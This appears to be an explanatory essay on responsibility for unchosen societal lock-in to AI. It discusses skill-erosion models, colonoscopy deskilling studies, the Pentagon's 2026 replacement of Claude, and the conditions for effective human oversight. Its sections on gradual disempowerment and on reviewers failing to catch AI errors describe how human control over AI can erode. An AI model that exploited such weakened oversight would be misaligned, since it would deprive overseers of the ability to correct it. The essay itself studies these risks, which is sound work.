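# Who is responsible when a society becomes locked in to AI systems without choosing to

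## What unchosen lock-in is and what "responsible" can mean

Lock-in is a state in which leaving an arrangement is so hard that people stay even when they would not now choose it. The arrangement can be a software package, a railway gauge, a way of staffing a hospital, or reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) for work that people used to do. As the people who knew how to do that work retire and nobody replaces them, switching the AI off gets harder. Unchosen lock-in results from many separate decisions, none of which was a decision to become locked in. This makes it hard to hold anyone responsible, because people usually assign responsibility for an outcome by looking for the decision behind it and asking who made it.

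Economists have mostly studied lock-in among customers. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) trace it to switching costs and network effects. A switching cost is the money or trouble it takes a buyer to change sellers. A network effect occurs when a product, such as a telephone network, becomes more useful to each person as more people adopt it. When people adopt a product one after another, early choices constrain later buyers, and leaving can become hard for a whole group as well as for each customer. Farrell and Klemperer add that lock-in is "seldom absolute", so the question in any particular case is how much money or trouble leaving would take and who could manage it.

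The definition depends on what would happen if people changed their minds, so people can be locked in and content. A locked-in arrangement also doesn't have to be the best one available. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which AI gradually brings about catastrophe, lock-in often results less from technical superiority than from sunk costs, organisational routines and the need to fit in with what others do. Small accidents can start it. So the fact that everyone still uses a system is weak evidence that they would choose it again.

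### Forty hospitals

In an invented case, forty hospitals in one region use the same developer's AI system to read scans. The hospitals also jointly run a course that teaches doctors to read scans unaided. Training costs money, and a hospital that stops training can still hire doctors the others have trained, so each hospital looks at its own budget and stops.

The course needs at least 11 of the 40 hospitals to take part, so it closes when the thirtieth withdraws. Eventually all 40 stop. Nobody wanted the course to close, and every hospital's plan depended on hiring doctors from it. The developer then raises its price.

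A single hospital that refused to stop could not have kept the course open, because the other 39 would have left and the course needs 11. At least 11 hospitals would have had to hold out together, and no hospital had any assurance that ten others would join it.

Every hospital may still have a legal right to cancel its contract and switch the system off, but that right is of little use if there are too few doctors to take over and nowhere to train more. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI could cause a civilisational disaster, makes the general point that an organisation can keep its legal authority over a system, and physical access to it, and still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. On this view, the important thing is reversibility, the practical ability to stop, replace or scale back an AI system soon enough to be useful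 and without intolerable expense or disruption. The forty hospitals have lost much of this ability without giving up any formal power.

The case is much simpler than anything in a real health service. It has one skill, one course and an exact threshold, which real managers would almost never know in advance. Because it is so simple, we can see exactly what each hospital did and what difference it made.

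### Dependence on AI, on a supplier, and on whoever is in charge

The hospital case mixes two kinds of dependence. The price rise looks like a familiar problem between a customer and a supplier. Farrell and Klemperer describe a common pattern in which sellers offer a bargain to win customers, then charge more once it would be costly for them to leave. If developers compete hard for early customers, the expected later profits pay for the early discounts, and the buyer may not lose over the whole life of the contract. But they think the outcome is usually worse than that, and even when it isn't, the people who pay the high price later may not be the ones who enjoyed the discount.

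Now suppose that a rival developer offers an equally good system and the hospitals can move to it overnight. The price rise fails, because the hospitals no longer depend on one supplier. But they still have no training course and cannot read scans without AI, so they depend on AI as much as before. The usual remedies for supplier lock-in, such as compatible products and portable data, would therefore not solve this deeper problem. They might even make it a little worse by making AI cheaper, which would give hospitals another reason not to train anybody.

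In *AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, Kim, Lee and colleagues use "AI Lock-In" for this second kind of dependence, an excessive reliance that erodes people's skills, leaves them less able to function independently, and exposes them to harm when the systems become unavailable or compromised. Their scenarios range from one person's fading skills to failures of national infrastructure. The question most relevant to responsibility is how such dependence can arise without anyone choosing it. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, uses "sociotechnical lock-in" for a state in which handing tasks to AI makes sense for each person, but together these choices create a problem for everyone. From here on, "unchosen lock-in" means collective dependence on AI as such that arises in this way.

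Writers on the long-term future often mean something else by "lock-in". *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set one up and gave it the means to defend itself. The paper says much less about whether anyone would want to do this. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), an essay on how events this century could shape the distant future, notes that the everyday picture of lock-in as a trap with no exit fits such cases badly, because the people in power could change course but won't.

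Deliberate entrenchment of this kind may be far more dangerous than anything that happens to forty hospitals, but responsibility for it is easier to assign, starting with whoever set up the institution. The distinction between deliberate and unchosen lock-in is not perfectly sharp, since Finnveden and colleagues allow that values might also settle by default, without much dedicated effort. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) comes closer to unchosen lock-in, arguing that humans could lose influence over society through present trends and incentives, without hostile AI or a sudden jump in AI capabilities. That paper is about existential catastrophe, but unchosen lock-in can be much smaller and still leave people wanting to know who let it happen.

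### Developers, deployers, regulators and users

Four parties could have done something about the training course. A developer is an organisation that builds an AI system and supplies it to others. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own activities, as each of the forty hospitals does. A regulator is a public body with authority to set or enforce rules. In the hospital case, this means any body that can set rules for medical training or for the AI system, which can include the legislature. A user is a person who works with an AI system or relies on its output, so both the doctor who sees the system's reading of a scan and the patient whose treatment depends on it are users.

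The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, makes similar distinctions. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which defines the Act's terms, uses "provider" for a developer and also for a body that has someone else develop a system and then markets it under its own name. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Someone who asks a chatbot at home about their own scan is therefore a user, not a deployer.

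One body can be several of these parties at once. A developer that runs its own system in its own offices is also a deployer. A health ministry that operates hospitals and writes the rules for them is both a deployer and a regulator, so it faces the budget pressure that led the hospitals to stop training and has the power to forbid them to stop. Under *Recital 83* of the AI Act, a business in the supply chain that acts in more than one role should meet all the obligations of each.

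An organisation's role and duties under the Act depend on what it does with an AI system, so they can also change. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a hospital that puts its own name on a high-risk system (one the Act legally classes as needing to meet its stricter requirements), or substantially modifies one, becomes that system's provider and takes on a provider's obligations. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must normally still supply technical documentation, warn of known limitations and give access for testing.

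The list of parties deliberately leaves out the AI system. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, accept that an AI system can cause things and have tasks, but hold that it cannot bear duties or blame because it cannot choose to act differently. They take this to be the dominant view among philosophers, and no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons. If the hospitals' managers said that the software had made the training course unnecessary, they would still have to answer for acting on that belief.

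### Five things "responsible" can mean

Porter and colleagues take apart the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", using distinctions that go back to the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Their scheme has four main senses of "responsible". For lock-in it helps to have five, because a duty to act can fall on someone who holds no special role:

- Someone who has caused an outcome did something that was among its causes, though it need not have been the only cause or the main one.
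- Someone who is to blame for an outcome deserves reproach for it.
- Someone who is liable for an outcome has to pay for it, through compensation or a legal penalty.
- Someone who holds a role has the tasks and duties that come with a position, as a safety inspector or a head of training does.
- Someone who has a duty to act from now on must help to bring about or prevent some future state of affairs, whatever they did in the past.

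Blame and liability are backward-looking forms of responsibility, because they concern what has already happened. A duty to act from now on is forward-looking, and the duties of a role mostly are too. Causation is a matter of fact, and the other forms of responsibility may or may not depend on it. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, adds an obligation to give reasons for one's actions to the people they affect, which can be backward- or forward-looking. A hospital manager might owe the region's patients an explanation even if it turns out to be a good one. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young, on whom Buddeberg draws, contrasted a liability model, which traces a harm to particular agents, with a social connection model, in which everyone who contributes to an unjust structure shares a duty to change it.

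Establishing who is responsible in one sense does not settle who is responsible in the others. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary, but not sufficient, for blame and for legal liability. On their account, a person is to blame only if they also could have acted differently, could have foreseen the result, and fell short of a duty or a standard of care that others could expect. People easily confuse causation with blame. Porter and colleagues cite guidance from NHS England, which runs the health service in England, advising people who investigate patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" altogether because readers hear blame in it.

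Liability is also distinct from blame. An employer may have to compensate the victim of an employee's carelessness without having been careless itself. Conversely, a hospital could deserve criticism for abandoning its training but owe no compensation, because a negligence claim requires a breach of a legal duty, and there may be no legal duty to keep a regional course running.

A legal answer can leave other questions of responsibility open. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent, pleaded guilty to endangerment, and was the only party to bear criminal liability. Porter and colleagues point to well-documented engineering failures behind the crash, but nobody charged Uber's self-driving unit for them. The conviction settled who would be punished but left open who else had caused the death, who else deserved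 blame, and who had to make the next car safer.

Forward-looking duties depend least on what someone did in the past. A health minister who takes office after the training course has closed did not cause the closure and owes no blame or compensation for it, but may still have a duty to act. Holding the office is not enough to establish that duty. Porter and colleagues say that a role should come with duties its holder can carry out, and a minister without money or legal powers over training could not reopen the course.

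Responsibility also depends on what "Occurrence O" is. Each hospital is clearly responsible for its own withdrawal, and the developer for its own price. Responsibility for the closure of the course is harder to assign. Each hospital is an institution with managers and a budget, so it can make a decision and defend it. The forty hospitals together could not, because they had no shared board and took no vote. Porter and colleagues' scheme covers AI systems, individual people and institutions, but leaves such groups for later work. Yet it took at least thirty of the hospitals to close the course, and all forty now depend on a system they can hardly do without, at a price they did not expect. It remains unclear who answers for this and who should have prevented it.

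## How separate choices add up to dependence

W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) is the classic account of how a market gets stuck. Arthur, an economist, modelled two technologies competing for adopters who arrive one at a time. Each adopter has a personal preference but also benefits from every earlier adopter of the technology they choose, an effect economists call increasing returns. Hila names the usual sources: people learn from experience with the technology, a larger network is worth more to each member, and production gets cheaper at scale.

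Suppose people are choosing between technologies A and B. Half of them get a value of 10 from A and 7 from B, and the other half get the reverse. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. At first people choose the technology they prefer, but they arrive in random order, and eventually one technology, say B, gets more than 30 adopters ahead. That lead is worth more than 3, so even people who prefer A now choose B, and the lead can only grow. Arthur proved that such a market is certain to settle on one technology eventually, and that the chance order of arrival determines which one. If A would have improved faster with use, the market may settle on the worse technology even though no adopter made a mistake.

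The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied, in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), that harmful lock-in is much rarer than this suggests. The favourite example was the QWERTY keyboard, which had supposedly kept the faster Dvorak layout from replacing it. Liebowitz and Margolis found that much of the evidence for Dvorak came from tests connected with its inventor, and that a 1956 US government experiment gave no good reason to retrain typists. They also argued that a market has failed only if people could have made a better choice with what they knew at the time, and if the improvement would have justified the expense. Regretting the choice in hindsight is not enough. They thought such failures should be uncommon because somebody can make money by fixing them. The owner of a better technology can sell it cheaply to early adopters,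 rent it out, or pay people to switch.

That is a good objection for keyboards and software. It carries less weight for dependence on AI, because nobody owns people's general ability to work without AI, so nobody can sell it at a discount to win the market back. An employer who pays to train people in unaided work may lose them to a competitor. A large employer with little staff turnover can recover the cost, though, so lock-in should be weaker there. Liebowitz and Margolis would add that staying put can be sensible once the burden of leaving outweighs the benefit. That seems right, but it doesn't explain how leaving became so burdensome.

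### When the alternative gets worse

In Arthur's model, a technology becomes hard to leave because it improves as more people use it. AI can become hard to leave even if it never improves, because the alternative is skilled human work, and people lose skills they stop practising. Lambiotte (2026) built a mathematical model of this process in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*.

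Every worker in the model has a skill s between 0 and 1 and either works unaided or uses AI. Unaided work earns s. AI-assisted work earns b − cx, where b is the benefit of AI, x is the share of workers using it, and c measures crowding, the loss of value when many people produce similar work with the same tools. An AI user's earnings don't depend on their own skill. Practice moves an unaided worker's skill towards 1, quickly at first and then more slowly (ds/dt = λ(1 − s)). Skill decays towards 0 in workers who rely on AI (ds/dt = −λs).

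From time to time, each worker reconsiders how they work. Usually the worker looks at a random colleague and, if the colleague works the other way, copies them with probability 1/2 + (β/2) × (the colleague's earnings − the worker's own). Lambiotte sets β at 0.8, so workers are more likely to copy a colleague who earns more, but don't always do so. Occasionally a worker ignores colleagues and picks a way of working at random, which Lambiotte calls exploration. Nobody plans ahead. An AI user may copy a skilled colleague who has high earnings, but will then earn only what their own faded skill allows.

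The last parameter compares how fast skills change with how often workers reconsider their choices. It is roughly 2λ divided by the rate at which they reconsider, and Lambiotte's standard value for it is 0.4. At that value, if workers reconsider about once a week, skills take about five weeks to adjust.

The next case leaves out crowding and exploration, except that a few people try the other way of working so that there is somebody to copy. In a population of experts, each person earns 1, so AI spreads among them only if b is above 1. Once everyone uses AI, people go back to unaided work only if b drops below about 0.32. Between about 0.32 and 1, a population of experts stays expert and a population of AI users stays dependent.

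### Why nobody returns at 0.5

Suppose using AI is worth 1.05 and relying on one's own expertise is worth 1. An expert who meets an AI user copies them with probability 0.52, and an AI user who meets an expert goes back to relying on their own skills with probability 0.48. This slight imbalance is enough for AI to spread, and skills decay as it does. Eventually everybody uses AI and is 5% better off than before, but can do very little without it.

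Then the value of AI falls to 0.5, perhaps because the developer raises its price. Everybody now earns half of what they earned as experts. If they all stopped using AI together and practised, they would soon earn close to 1 again. But somebody who stops alone starts with almost no skill and earns almost nothing. An AI user who meets this person stops too with probability 0.3, while the person who stopped goes back to AI with probability 0.7 when they meet a user. These odds improve as skill returns, but most people give up too early for that to help.

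Lambiotte works out when a few such holdouts can start a wider return. Each holdout must win over more than one AI user, on average, before giving up, which happens exactly when a holdout's skill, averaged over the time they hold out, is higher than the value of AI-assisted work. With that value at 0.5, Lambiotte's formula gives an average skill of about 0.28, and each holdout wins over only about 0.7 others. A hundred holdouts would produce 70 new ones, those 70 would produce 49, and the movement would die out. Simulations match the formula. When Lambiotte placed 20 holdouts among 10,000 AI users, their chance of turning the population around vanished as b rose from 0.30 to 0.34.

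The return threshold depends on how fast people relearn a skill, not on how fast they lost it. By the time everybody depends on AI, everybody's skill is near zero, whether the decline took a month or a decade, so the threshold depends on how much skill a holdout can regain before giving up. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, which would still be just too low in this example. Getting people to persist for longer has a similar effect because it gives them more time to practise.

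How fast people forget skills matters earlier, while some people still work unaided. With AI worth 0.6, a population tips into full dependence when 71% of people use AI if skills fade at half the standard rate, and when 48% do if skills fade at twice the standard rate.

Who still has the skill also matters. Lambiotte compared populations in which 70% of workers used AI and the average skill was 0.6. When people working unaided had enough of the skill, they earned visibly more than AI users, and others went back to working unaided. When AI users had most of it, their colleagues couldn't see it in their earnings and the skill decayed, so everybody ended up dependent. An unaided worker's skill had about three times the influence of the same skill in an AI user. A government that surveyed only a profession's average skill could therefore miss how close the profession was to dependence.

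A temporary increase in the value of AI can also cause lasting dependence. In another set of simulations, which allowed a little exploration, Lambiotte temporarily raised this value from 0.6 to 1.2. Every population returned to mostly unaided work after 15 time units at the higher value, but none did after 17. If people reconsider weekly, 17 time units is about four months, well within the length of an introductory offer.

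### What Lambiotte's model leaves out

Lambiotte did not calibrate the model against data, so 0.32 is not an estimate for any real profession. The model's workers are identical, can meet any other worker, and imitate one another without looking ahead. Lambiotte tried other imitation rules and still found populations that could get stuck, but at different thresholds.

The worked example leaves out crowding and exploration, which also makes the trap look harder to escape than it may be. Crowding makes AI use less rewarding as it spreads. With c at 0.3, the return threshold rises to 0.62, and the people in the example would go back to unaided work after all. Exploration means that some people keep trying the other way of working. If workers choose at random in 2% of their decisions, the range in which a population can get stuck shrinks from 0.32–1 to 0.48–0.82. The range shrinks further if experts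 get better work out of AI tools than novices do.

In another respect, the model is too optimistic. Its workers need no teachers and relearn fastest when they have lost all their skill, whereas the doctors in the forty hospitals had nowhere left to train. The model also leaves out older workers retiring with their skills and younger ones never acquiring them, which are probably the more common ways for a profession to lose a skill.

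### A failure to move together, or a standing temptation

When an AI user earns 0.5 and an expert earns 1, the dependent workers in Lambiotte's model have a coordination problem. If they all stopped using AI together and regained their skills, nobody would have a reason to start again, so one successful joint effort would be enough.

Hila describes a harder case. Checking an AI system's output takes time, and the benefit, information that everybody can trust, goes mostly to others. Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by skipping the checks whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody skipped them. Careful users then fall behind, and Hila expects many of them to give up checking too, a result he calls "delegation lock-in". Even if everybody agreed to start checking again, each would still be tempted to stop, so the agreement would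 need support from measures such as audits, penalties, or rules about showing where information came from.

Hila also revises Arthur's formula so that the value of using AI is P(n)/C + rn, where n is the number of users, P the quality of the results, C the effort they take, and r the gain from doing what others do. Past some level of use, quality falls because errors spread and fewer people can spot them. But the gain from fitting in keeps rising, so people may go on using AI while the results get worse. Hila thinks a stubborn minority who keep checking could prevent this, as could institutions that reward checking. The paper offers no data on which outcome is more likely.

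In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) present a model in which lost skill is hard to recover. Capability H changes according to dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD, where D is the share of work that people delegate to AI, α is the speed of learning, β is the speed of forgetting, and the small number ε is what a complete beginner can pick up from education. Because learning depends on H, people with little skill left learn slowly. Lambiotte instead assumes that people with the least skill learn fastest. If Park and colleagues are right about this, recovery would take a long time even after people jointly decided to stop using AI. They call the dependent state practically irreversible when ε is small, although recovery in their equation speeds up once people have regained some skill.

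In simulations with 100 people, the researchers raised the capability of AI, K, on a scale where 1 means full human capability. Average human capability stayed above 0.80 as long as K was below 0.80, but it was 0.59 when K reached 0.85 and 0.16 at 0.90. The researchers put the threshold at about 0.85, where a small improvement in AI reduces human skill the most. When they solved their equations without random variation, people working unaided stayed that way for any K below 1, which matches Lambiotte's condition that experts adopt AI only above b = 1. In the simulations, chance pushes some people into dependence before K reaches 1.

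Park and colleagues also tested a rule requiring people to do some of their work without AI. With K at 0.90, reserving 20% of tasks raised average capability from 0.159 to 0.305. They describe this as preserving 92% more capability, which is correct but makes the result sound better than it is, because people would still have less than a third of full capability. Reserving 40% raised the average to 0.528, just over the 0.5 that the paper treats as resilient. The second 10% of tasks reserved added more capability than the first, the third added more than the second, and the fourth added about as much as the third. The effect of a small quota could therefore be a poor guide to the effect of a larger one.

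Park and colleagues call the 0.85 threshold a hypothesis derived from their model. By the paper's own measure, which compares AI test scores with those of human experts, GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in 2023. If the threshold were real and benchmark scores were a fair guide to K, skills should already have begun to collapse in much professional work. Park and colleagues, however, treat these scores as upper bounds on K. They fitted the model to real data from four fields, but for each field they chose the rate of forgetting to match a single measured decline, so the model was bound to match. One of the four declines came from a study of Polish doctors.

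### Evidence from colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The centres used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

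Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 unaided examinations (22.4%). Detection fell at all four centres, and the overall drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, no better than the doctors' unaided rate before AI was introduced.

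The study has weaknesses. It did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after AI was introduced, and the two groups differed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the start of 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Centres with the highest detection rates beforehand saw the largest falls, as would be expected if some of those rates had been high by luck. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

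A newer trial, by contrast, found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant, but three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect in that group.

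Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. In Lambiotte's terms, that would mean fast relearning and an easier return. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* is similarly reassuring. It comments on a study by Okumura and colleagues, who followed doctors for three years and found that their unaided detection held up. Over three years, however, doctors may also improve through experience, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, and that could hide a loss.

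Only a small part of this account has been observed. One study found that unaided detection fell by about a fifth, and a later trial with a different design found no fall. The rest is still theoretical, since no study here shows skills falling anywhere near zero or a profession crossing a threshold beyond which it could not go back. The studies' designs determined when the doctors used AI, so the results cannot show whether people become dependent by imitating each other. Kim and colleagues hold that AI lock-in is already emerging among individuals, societies and nations, but they develop the claim through scenarios that illustrate the danger rather than measure it.

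### From one skill to a whole society

*Gradual Disempowerment* applies similar reasoning to the economy, culture and the state. It argues that these systems serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought to function, so they cannot neglect people entirely. If AI takes over the work, the systems need people less, and people become less able to steer them as a result. For example, a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want than one that lives on taxes from their wages.

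Competition adds to this dependence because a firm that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that lets AI decide. Even managers who dislike the trend therefore have reason to join it. The paper also describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take it over. A student who hears that AI will soon read all scans may decide not to train in reading them. If enough students do the same, hospitals will need the AI even if it works less well than expected. In Lambiotte's model, skills fade only after people start using AI, but anticipatory disinvestment can erode them before then.

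*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that governments may not step in, because pressure spreads from one social system to another. Firms that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on influencing law and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. The paper supports each step with argument and historical comparison, but it has no equations comparable to Lambiotte's and no measurements of the process as a whole.

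*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that people in this story are far too passive, and that every feedback loop in it makes matters worse. People who feel threatened by a technology tend to organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, farm labourers did so in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The paper also questions whether AI will spread evenly enough to make disempowerment "global and permanent", since the European Union, China and the United States regulate it so differently.

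This objection weakens the prediction of a worldwide, permanent loss of control more than it weakens the idea of unchosen lock-in. A single profession can lose a skill without protest, especially if its members are earning 5% more at the time. Differences in law between countries would leave some with experts who could teach the others again, but would not stop any particular country from becoming dependent. Protest may also come too late or achieve little, and the critique itself concedes that the direct impact of the early machine-breakers was often short-lived.

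Political conflict could also reinforce lock-in. According to the critique, workers, firms and investors whose incomes depend on AI could form a powerful bloc to defend it. A country might then find AI hard to give up even if it still had plenty of people who could do the work.

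## What it takes to keep AI use reversible and overseen

Lock-in is easier to prevent than to undo, so most of the duties anyone might have about it are duties to preserve reversibility and oversight before they are lost. Oversight is people's ability to understand, check, correct and stop what the system does. People need it to know when to leave a failing system, but spotting the failure helps little if they can't leave.

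### Who can go back, how fast, at what cost, and to what

Calling an AI system reversible leaves open who can reverse the decision to use it, how long that would take, what it would cost, and what people would go back to. At the forty hospitals, the managers who can end a contract cannot restore the old way of working, because no single hospital can reopen the training course.

Suppose the hospitals agree to reopen the course, and a doctor needs three years to learn to read scans. Three years is soon enough if the developer is raising its price a little every year, but far too long if the system has begun to miss tumours. The wait would delay diagnoses as well as cost money, and patients would bear much of that burden without having had a say. The first doctors to finish the new course would also be beginners, so the region would get back less expertise than it had lost.

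A hospital can leave an AI system by changing supplier, scaling back its use of AI, or working without AI. Changing supplier requires a rival developer with a comparable system and a way to move the hospital's data. Scaling back, perhaps by leaving routine scans to the AI and giving the difficult ones to doctors, requires some doctors who can still read them and a way of telling which scans are difficult. Working without AI requires fallback capacity, meaning the skills, staff, records and tools to do the task without the system. Having one of these options doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a hospital with plenty of trained doctors could stop using AI but couldn't change supplier if there were only one developer.

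Each of these exits requires the means to leave as well as the legal right. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that a whole society can delegate a great deal to AI without disempowering its people if they keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. It is hard to know whether a right is still effective when nobody has used it for years.

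One way to test whether an institution can manage without an AI system is to switch the system off for a day. The Polish centres in the colonoscopy study worked without AI on some days, which let researchers see that unaided detection had fallen. But a short trial can mislead, because a hospital may get through one day on overtime and postponed appointments even if it could not get through a month.

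### How the US Defense Department gave up Claude

These distinctions can be tested on a real case. In 2026 the US Defense Department removed Claude, an AI system that many of its staff relied on. Claude is a large language model (an AI system trained on text) made by the company Anthropic. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, it had until recently been the only such model publicly known to be on the department's classified networks. Staff used it to summarise intelligence, search large datasets and write software. It also ran inside Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting operated by the contractor Palantir.

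The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In mid-February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quoted an official saying any break would need "an orderly replacement". Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported that President Trump announced on 27 February that the government would stop using Anthropic's technology, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk.

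Reports differ on the date of the formal designation. A Reuters story in the Air Force Times gives 3 March, while O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, quote a 5 March department statement saying it had informed the company. Trump gave the military six months to phase Claude out. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes a 6 March memo that set a 180-day limit, which would have ended on 2 September.

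A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model was simple, but people had built software, prompts and automated workflows around Claude, and Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven. The department also had to certify the replacements for its classified networks. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that this could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaced an existing one. In mid-March the department's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start moving the Anthropic products then in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

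Many users didn't want to stop using Claude. Some staff delayed because they were still building workflows with it, the Air Force Times reported, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping the two sides would settle before the deadline. Others considered removing Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly. For some tasks, people went back to searching data by hand in Excel.

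The department narrowly missed its deadline. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The BBC reported on 5 October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to a Korean news report by 정, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026). The Korean report says this was about two months after an end-of-August target, but its own dates imply about five weeks. Later in October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not affected operations, according to Stan's *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (2026). Sankar was not a neutral judge, because Palantir had done much of the replacement work.

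Anthropic went to court to challenge its designation as a supply-chain risk. Federal Times reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Anthropic said it might ask the full court to review the decision. A California court had dealt with a designation under a second law, but Michael said earlier in September that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk.

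So the department took about seven months from its formal notice to switch, well under Saunders's estimate. It had advantages that the forty hospitals lack. Hegseth could order the whole department to switch, and staff obeyed because, in one official's words, "no one wants to end their career over this". The department could also turn to OpenAI, Google and xAI, and OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the blacklisting. It is harder to judge how much the switch hurt the department's work. Saunders spoke of lost productivity, but Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude.

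The department was evidently not locked in to Claude, because it left. The resistance to leaving is weak evidence of lock-in, since many of the users who were slow to switch thought Claude was the best tool and would have chosen it again.

The phase-out is very little evidence of whether the department could stop using AI. The department ended up with several AI suppliers instead of one, an arrangement Michael thought it should have had all along. Lockheed Martin, a military contractor that said it depended on no single supplier of language models, had expected minimal disruption. But at the conference where Michael spoke, another official told Vincent about a rule requiring staff to run all work through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office. The return to Excel suggests that the department could still do some work without AI, but nobody had to test whether analysts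 could do the rest of Claude's work without another model.

Changing supplier can also weaken oversight for a while. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that she worried about the early stages of the change. Users had learned by trial and error which of Claude's answers to double-check. They might keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

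### What a supervisor must know, have time for and be able to do

A supervisor needs more than familiarity with a system's mistakes. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions: enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, control over one's own actions, and intentions that fit the role. According to the paper, the first three together are enough to make someone morally responsible. An organisation that appoints a supervisor without giving them power or information may therefore get very little supervision, even though it has someone to blame.

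Requiring a person to approve every decision doesn't ensure oversight, because they may click "approve" each time without using their judgement. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) doesn't count such a person as an overseer. Its definition can include someone who stays out of individual decisions, provided that they have prepared for the role and can step in when necessary.

People overseeing AI often lack the time to check its work. Suppose a doctor must sign off 200 AI readings in an eight-hour day, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each. If an independent reading takes ten minutes, the doctor can properly check 48 and must take the other 152 on trust.

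Even people with enough time tend to accept a system's answer, which researchers call automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study of 40 clinicians who looked for a torn knee ligament on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This suggests that human reviewers will catch fewer of an AI system's mistakes than one would expect from their skill. It doesn't show that AI made the clinicians worse overall, because the figure leaves out any errors that the AI prevented.

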